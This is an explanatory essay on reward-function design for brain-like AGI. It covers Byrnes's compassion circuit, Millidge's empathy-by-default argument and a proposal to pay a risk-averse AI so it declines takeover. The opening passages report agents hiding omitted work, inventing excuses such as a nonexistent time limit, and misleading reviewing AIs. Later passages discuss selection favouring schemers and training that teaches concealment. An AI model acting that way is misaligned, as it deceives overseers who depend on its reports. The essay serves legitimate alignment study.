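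When another AI pointed out something missing from its work, a model might call it a known limitation or blame a time limit that didn't exist. Some of these excuses convinced the reviewing AI, occasionally even when it had been told to look for that kind of cheating. This is a practical problem for plans in which AIs supervise other AIs. It also matters for plans to have AIs do alignment research, much of which nobody can check quickly.

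Redwood Research suspects that faulty rewards are the main cause of this behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that a grader gives 10 points for a report that looks complete and 6 for one with a visible failure. A model that attempts the hardest part succeeds half the time, so it averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 points. If it silently skips that part, the grader notices 20 percent of the time and gives 4 points, so skipping averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. Training would favour skipping as long as the grader noticed fewer than a third of omissions. Admitting the omission would always score 4, the lowest average of the three.

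This resembles Byrnes's argument that a penalty for lying becomes a penalty for getting caught, but the behaviour doesn't look much like the scheming he predicts. When Redwood Research asked a model directly whether it had followed all its instructions, the model typically admitted at once that it hadn't. A schemer would have a reason to keep hiding this. Redwood Research thinks the models have a collection of habits that make their work look successful, but probably no coherent plan or intention to sabotage anything.

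The evidence also comes from one researcher's experience, supplemented by conversations with others. The projects were unusually hard and the agents often ran for a long time without supervision, so people who work closely with the models on ordinary programming probably see these faults less often. It was sometimes unclear whether a model was misbehaving or was unable to do the work. Opus 4.6 was noticeably better than Opus 4.5 at finishing what it started.

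Redwood Research nevertheless describes how these habits could lead to scheming. Developers discard training methods that produce models which behave badly in use. If training keeps rewarding cheating, this selection favours models that cheat in training and behave well afterwards. A schemer would do both, because cheating in training would protect its goals from change and behaving well afterwards would earn it trust. Other kinds of model would also behave this way, so the argument is a reason for concern about future models and not evidence that existing ones scheme.

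### Byrnes's prediction about o3

In April 2025, a reader asked Byrnes about OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model known for lying about its work. Byrnes called this a minor problem in the training set-up and expected the big companies to fix it very soon, without new ideas, if they hadn't already. He argued that if a model can learn that a correct mathematical answer is good, it can learn in the same way that flagrant lying and cheating are bad, because developers can easily detect both.

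His prediction looks partly right. Redwood Research had not seen Anthropic's later models tell direct, clear and obviously intentional lies. But the models still misled people by exaggerating and leaving things out, and on very hard tasks they often cheated without clearly saying so. Training meant to give the models a good character had not stopped this behaviour. Neither had *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell a model during training that a certain kind of cheating is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to cheat where cheating is forbidden. If this behaviour counts as dishonesty, the companies did not solve the problem as quickly as Byrnes expected.

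The test is inexact because Byrnes was talking about o3, while Redwood Research mostly used another company's models. The experiment in which later versions of o3 increasingly broke a promise in order to please their grader is also inconclusive, because safety training was deliberately left out of that training run.

What remained roughly fits Byrnes's wider argument, since he thinks developers can fix the faults they see. Redwood Research makes a similar forecast. It gives about a 70 percent chance that the behaviour it describes will be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45 percent that it will almost disappear. It thinks similar problems are very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it.

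It is harder to say how much better or worse a brain-like AGI would be. Language models start with decent behaviour copied from people, which may limit the effect of bad rewards. Their training text also includes many descriptions of cheating, including cheating by AIs, whereas a learner that started without any text would at first have no such examples to copy. But its designers would also have to score its work, and they would have the same trouble with tasks that nobody can check. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning on the job, so each bluff that earned a reward would make another more likely.

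## Whether a reward function for caring about people can be built

If Byrnes is right that human kindness comes from innate rewards, at least one reward function leads a capable learner to care about others. Designers could try to identify that function and write a similar one.

Byrnes taught himself neuroscience largely to answer this question. He sets out his hypothesis in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he first posted in 2024 and last revised in May 2026.

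### How one person's pain could become another's reward signal

The Steering Subsystem sends out rewards without access to anything a person has learned about other people. Yet if Jun tells someone that Xiu finds them cute, they immediately feel something, and they would feel something different if Jun had named Fang instead of Xiu. Some mechanism must connect the learned thought to the innate reaction, and explaining how it does so is a form of the *symbol grounding problem*.

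Suppose Maya sees her friend Leo trap his hand in a car door. Byrnes hypothesizes that her brain goes through four steps in a fraction of a second.

1. Innate circuits in her brainstem respond to simple signs of a person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They turn on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that Byrnes labels "thinking of a conspecific", meaning a member of the same species. They also pull her attention to Leo and away from any daydream.
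2. The signal briefly stops her from attending to her own body. The part of her cortex that models feelings normally has to match what her body reports. Without that constraint, it settles on whatever feeling fits the rest of her thoughts. Those are about Leo, so it settles on pain.
3. A learned predictor has spent Maya's life forecasting her own displeasure from activity in that part of the cortex, and it now forecasts displeasure. Because the "conspecific" signal is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the displeasure as Leo's.
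4. The Steering Subsystem also has a setting for whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. Leo is a friend, so his displeasure produces negative reward. Maya feels bad, and her critic learns to rate plans that hurt Leo as bad and plans that help him as good.

Byrnes adds that the reaction is stronger when the other person seems important. He writes no formula, but a simple one captures the idea:

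reward = importance × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure

| Person Maya is thinking of | Importance | Friendship | Apparent pleasure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, with his hand trapped | 1.5 | 1 | −6 | −9 |
| Her boss, who is in a good mood | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| A stranger in the news, injured | 0.2 | 0.5 | −6 | −0.6 |
| A hated rival, with his hand trapped | 1 | −0.5 | −6 | 3 |

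The numbers are invented. The last row shows why Byrnes calls this the "compassion / spite circuit", since a negative friendship setting makes someone else's pain rewarding.

That evening at home, Maya remembers Leo's hand. No face is in view, but other predictors have learned to associate thoughts of Leo with the "conspecific" signal, so the signal turns on and she feels bad again.

### Why the reward depends on thoughts

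This reward is non-behaviorist because it depends on what Maya is thinking. If she had deliberately shut the door on Leo's hand and nobody could ever find out, she would still know that he was in pain and would still get the negative reward. She would get a behaviorist penalty only if someone caught her. Byrnes makes the same point with a button that hurts aliens too far away to ever affect him. He would feel displeasure at pressing it because he would know what it did.

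Basing reward on thoughts also keeps a brain from learning to ignore things that are out of sight. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes imagines a person whose brain produces negative reward only when a spider is in view. That person could stop the negative reward by closing their eyes, and would soon learn not to worry about spiders they can't see. If the belief that a spider is nearby is enough to trigger negative reward, closing their eyes doesn't help. For the same reason, sympathy for a friend lasts when the friend is absent.

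Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want others to like them. When Zoe makes eye contact with someone, she is thinking about that person when their circuit responds to her feelings, so the circuit often rewards them for Zoe's good feelings about them. He calls this *Approval Reward*, and the reward for a friend's happiness in general *Sympathy Reward*. People can also get a little Approval Reward by imagining how they would look to someone they admire. He guesses that many people do this thousands of times a day, and he identifies the feeling with pride. Pride matters for alignment because it gives people preferences about how they act, as well as about how the world ends up.

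His confidence falls as the hypothesis gets more specific. He considers the innate detectors and learned predictors "rock-solid", feels pretty good about the brief shift of attention away from the body, and calls the compassion circuit speculative and oversimplified at best. One of the theory's predictions, which he hasn't checked, is that people who are hard to excite should care more about status relative to compassion, because a distant voice won't engage their circuit but direct eye contact will.

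### What experiments on mice have found

The hypothesis requires innate social circuits in the hypothalamus or brainstem, and researchers have found some in mice. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied the need for company by separating mice from their cage mates and later reuniting them. According to Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology, isolated mice interact more than usual after a reunion. The length and intensity of this "social rebound" show how much company a mouse needed. The team chose females because mating and aggression complicate encounters between males, according to Harvard Magazine (2024).

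The researchers recorded activity in a small region of the hypothalamus and found one group of neurons that became active when mice were isolated and another that became active when they were reunited. The Transmitter compares them to hunger neurons, where one group responds to a lack of food and another to eating. The reunion neurons became active after the mice touched each other, and touch reduced the need for company.

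A second study, *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* (2025), had less consistent results. After living alone for three days, female mice investigated and mounted other females more often and made more ultrasonic calls. The researchers identified neurons in the same part of the hypothalamus that became active during these encounters, then interfered with these neurons in three ways.

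| Intervention | Investigation | Calls | Mounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporarily silencing the neurons in isolated mice | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Destroying the neurons in isolated mice | No decrease | No decrease | Fell sharply |
| Activating the neurons in mice that lived in groups | Rose | Rose | Did not reproduce the effect of isolation |

If these neurons were essential for investigation and calls, destroying them should have reduced both. Other neurons may have taken over after the damage. One peer reviewer also objected that the study drew conclusions from effects that weren't statistically significant.

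These experiments support the idea that the Steering Subsystem contains innate social drives, but a need for company isn't compassion. A lonely mouse might want company the way a hungry mouse wants food, without caring how the other mice feel. Byrnes agrees that loneliness and compassion probably have separate circuits.

Byrnes cites two studies of helping, which come closer to compassion. In one, rats chose the arm of a maze that benefited another rat. In the other, rats freed a trapped companion only if they were on friendly terms with it. He admits that his circuit isn't needed to explain either result, since rats might squeak when they are happy and find another rat's happy squeak rewarding in itself. A better test would be to find the "conspecific" signal. He suggests starting with the brain's innate face detector, tracing its outputs and studying each destination in turn.

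### Whether empathy comes free with learning

If Byrnes is right, designers need to understand and copy a special circuit. Beren Millidge is more hopeful in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), because he thinks an ordinary critic and world model will produce empathy without such a circuit.

No critic can experience every situation, so it has to generalize from the ones it has experienced. Millidge argues that a good world model will represent an experience such as eating or being in pain in much the same way no matter who has it. Keeping separate versions of every concept for oneself and for others would take at least twice as much storage and data. The critic will therefore assign some of the value of one's own pleasure to other people's pleasure. In his account, empathy begins as a mistake in generalization, and evolution later strengthens empathy for some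 people and suppresses it for others.

This explains why people empathize more with those who resemble them, and with species more closely related to humans. Millidge also cites a brain-imaging study in which Israeli and Palestinian adolescents at first showed an empathic response to people on both sides of the conflict, then suppressed it for the opposing side. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* likewise argues that people feel empathy by default for anyone they model as similar to themselves, because the brain uses the same circuits for other people's emotions as for its own.

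If Millidge is right, an AGI might develop some concern for people even if its designers don't know how to code it. He suggests designers could encourage this by choosing suitable training data or editing how the AGI represents people. But he admits that an AGI in a data centre, with no body and a mind that can be copied, might not see itself as very similar to a human.

Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) with the example of tofu and feta. They look alike, but someone who likes one doesn't go on liking the other by mistake, because a single bite corrects the error. He argues that the difference between eating tofu and watching someone else eat it is just as obvious.

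The mistake would disappear just as the warehouse robot's liking for yellow signs did. Suppose eating chocolate earns 10 points, and the critic at first rates seeing Ahmed eat chocolate at 6 because the two are similar. No reward follows, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the rating halves each time, from 6 to 3, then to 1.5 and 0.75.

Byrnes concedes that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. He also accepts that the concepts still overlap after the feelings separate, and his own circuit relies on that overlap. But he denies that the overlap produces lasting care by itself.

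Millidge and Byrnes came closer to agreement in an exchange under Millidge's post. Millidge said that people do lose some empathy as they get older and see more suffering. Where they don't, he thinks another part of the brain may check whether the feeling concerns a friend or an enemy and then send real reward, which is similar to Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting. Millidge also told another reader that this kind of empathy would not survive strong optimization, and that he saw it as a starting signal for designers to build on.

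A reader of Byrnes's reply suggests another way empathy could last without a special circuit. Being nice to people is useful in nearly every environment, so ordinary learning may never correct the habit. Byrnes answers that people readily drop childhood habits that stop being useful. He spent his childhood learning that he must not drive a car, then started driving without hesitation when he was old enough. He also notes that teenagers often stop caring how their parents feel while still depending on them.

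Byrnes's argument is stronger than the reader's if the AGI keeps learning. A mistake in generalization lasts only if something prevents the critic from correcting it, and designers would have to build that mechanism. The reader's suggestion might explain good manners, but a habit that lasts because it benefits the agent is the conditional cooperation that worried Byrnes in his exchange with Barnett.

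### What psychopathy can and cannot show

Psychopathy doesn't settle the disagreement, because Byrnes and Millidge can each explain it. Some people with psychopathy understand others well but feel little for them, which Byrnes would expect in someone whose social circuits are weak. Millidge thinks the popular image of a psychopath as a normal person without empathy is wrong. Psychopaths also tend to have blunted emotions and poor self-control, take extreme risks, and learn badly from punishment. Many have an underactive or otherwise abnormal amygdala. Millidge infers that their critics and other learned predictors work badly in general, and that the lack of empathy is one result.

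Evidence about the amygdala doesn't distinguish between the two theories, because Byrnes also places many of his predictors there. Damage to them could disable his circuit as well as Millidge's. The wider learning problems fit Millidge's view somewhat better, but the disorder's symptoms may have more than one cause.

One reader claimed that many psychopaths learned to be antisocial during abusive childhoods, and that many behave well in stable surroundings with strong social feedback. Even if that is true, good behaviour that depends on feedback isn't the same as caring. Psychopathy shows that a human mind can understand other people's feelings without being moved by them, but it doesn't show which part is missing or whether an AGI without human drives would be similar.

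### A field of reward-function design

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes complains that almost nobody works on this question. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where people interested in AI study how the cortex learns and mostly ignore the hypothalamus and brainstem.

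The reward function is a small part of the code but has a large effect on what the program learns. If AlphaZero gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing, it learns to win. If a programmer swaps the signs, the same program becomes superhuman at losing.

Byrnes wants neuroscientists to find out how the human reward function produces compassion, and AI researchers to consider a much wider range of reward functions. A companion post collects starting ideas for the second task, including rewards that depend on thoughts, preferences about conduct, and limits on how much the reward continues to shape an agent's desires. He says he hasn't yet worked out how to combine them.

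One reader thought the same field was needed for language models, whose developers already use complicated rewards based on written principles. The reader believed researchers mostly study the results of the few rewards companies have chosen and rarely compare alternatives.

Another proposal is to put many AIs in a simulated world and search automatically for reward functions that make them cooperate. Byrnes agrees that some settings will need trial and error. People differ in the strength of their innate drives, and he thinks nearly every drive causes serious psychological problems at either extreme. But a search can succeed only if the candidates include some good reward functions, so he thinks theory has to come first. AIs that grew up with other AIs in a simulation might also feel compassion for each other but not for people.

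A third reader proposed that the agent treat reward as evidence of what is valuable, rather than as valuable in itself. The reward it receives would be r = θ + ε, where θ is the true value and ε is random error. An agent that wanted θ would have no reason to seize control of r, since that would spoil its evidence without changing θ, just as forcing up a thermometer's needle doesn't warm the room. It would also have a reason to avoid irreversible actions while it was unsure of θ. Byrnes found the proposal confusing. At the least, designers would still have to choose what θ is and how the reward gives evidence of it.

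### Paying a cautious AI

A commenter on the starter pack claimed to have a satisfactory answer already, one that doesn't require the AI to care about anyone. The designers would give the AI this utility function, in which w is its wealth:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

The number α sets how risk-averse the AI is. Utility rises quickly at first, then levels off just below 1, so a vast fortune is worth only slightly more than a modest one.

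Suppose α is 0.1 per dollar and the AI starts with nothing. It can accept a guaranteed payment for its work or attempt a takeover that would bring it $1 trillion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The takeover's expected utility is almost equal to its chance of success, p, so the AI prefers any payment larger than −ln(1 − p)/α.

| Chance that the takeover succeeds | Payment that satisfies the cautious AI | Payment that satisfies an AI that values every dollar equally |
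|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.05 | $100 billion |
| 50% | $6.93 | $500 billion |
| 99% | $46.05 | $990 billion |

These amounts don't depend on what the AI would buy. The commenter sees this as a great advantage, because designers would not have to identify the AI's other goals or find "human flourishing" in its world model.

To train such an AI, the commenter quotes a method credited to the philosopher William MacAskill, *payment-augmented reinforcement learning*. During training, developers pay the AI real money and let it see each payment. Leaving out discounting, they choose each payment so that

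u(wealth after) − u(wealth before) = β × reward

where β is a fixed scale. Added up over a whole task, the utility gained equals β times the total reward, so any behaviour that raises expected reward also raises expected utility. If α and β are both 0.1 and the AI earns one point of reward in each of three steps, the payments are $1.05, $1.18 and $1.34. They rise because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The method teaches caution only in tasks with more than two possible total rewards.

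The commenter's conclusion that reward hacking becomes impossible doesn't follow. If the reward function gives points for a lie that nobody catches, the AI gets money for it too. Because reward and utility rank every behaviour in the same order, training can't distinguish an AI that wants money in this cautious way from one that wants reward, or from one with some other goal that happened to earn reward.

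The AI must also trust people to pay. If it thinks they will pay with probability q, its expected utility from cooperating can't exceed q, however large the payment. It will cooperate only if q is greater than p, its chance of winning. A superintelligence with a 99.9 percent chance of winning would therefore need to be more than 99.9 percent sure of being paid. To address this, the commenter proposes giving the AI its own account at the end of training.

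The proposal is worth testing on AIs that might lose a fight, and it could reduce their reasons to start one. But it relies on incentives, as Barnett does, and addresses a different question from Byrnes's. In response to other suggestions on the post, Byrnes points out that someone still has to turn a description of what an AGI should want into a reward function, written in code that works on a world model whose contents nobody has labelled.

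### How people game their own sympathy

A reward that depends on thoughts may be as easy to exploit as one that depends on behaviour. Byrnes has partly conceded this, and *Social drives 1* describes how people exploit such a reward. A friend's suffering feels bad, so people can feel better either by helping or by avoiding sympathy. To avoid it, they can look away, concentrate on a person's deformities instead of their face, or decide that the person is an enemy, doesn't matter or is doing fine. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things, and he finds it more puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend.

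Part of his answer is Approval Reward. Suppose Maya can stop Leo's pain immediately, but the effort lowers her reward by 3 points. Imagining herself as someone who helps adds 4 points, and imagining herself as someone who doesn't subtracts 5.

| What Maya does | Reward with sympathy alone | Reward with sympathy and approval |
|---|---|---|
| Watches and does nothing | −9 | −14 |
| Looks away | 0 | −5 |
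| Helps Leo | −3 | 1 |

She does best by looking away if sympathy is her only reward, but by helping if she has both rewards. Byrnes adds that anxiety can force a person's attention back to a problem, and that love and other social drives also play a part.

Approval Reward restrains sympathy in another way. An agent that wanted only to see people happy would have a reason to slip antidepressants into their drinks or put them in machines that simulate a pleasant life. Byrnes thinks sympathy slightly inclines people to do such things, but that Approval Reward usually outweighs it. An AGI with a perfect copy of human sympathy and no other motives might therefore be dangerous.

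The human reward function works tolerably well because several drives limit each other and because people have few ways of changing their own brains. It still has not prevented slavery and mass murder. An AGI could edit its own predictors that detect suffering, or find a much better argument than any human has for regarding people as unimportant. Nobody has shown that the same balance of drives would hold in an AGI.

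### Training on what happens inside a model

Researchers have begun to use the internal activity of language models as a training signal. Marc Carauleanu, who has made claims about empathy similar to Millidge's, reported one such experiment with colleagues in 2025. They trained language models so that statements about the model itself and matching statements about others produced more similar internal activity. In a test scenario, the trained models were much less likely to mislead a would-be burglar about which room held a valuable object.

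The result shows that developers can change a model's behaviour by training on its internal activity, but it is weak evidence that the model cares about people. A model that confuses its own situation with the burglar's might name the right room without any concern for honesty, and most people would consider the lie justified anyway. As in Byrnes's example of tofu and feta, continued training on practical tasks might also undo the confusion, because an agent has to distinguish itself from others to act competently.

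Training on a model's thoughts could also teach it to conceal them. OpenAI has hidden its models' written reasoning from the graders that score their answers, which avoids rewarding the models for reasoning that merely looks good.

Brain-like AGI might be less exposed to this danger than a language model. Training a language model on a signal from its internal activity can also change the activity that produces the signal. In Byrnes's design, the world model learns from its prediction errors, so reward can't directly rewrite the AGI's concept of a person in pain. One reader of his hypothesis argued that forgetting such concepts would also make an agent worse at planning. But reward would still affect what the AGI chose to think about, which is how people manage to avoid thinking about others' pain.
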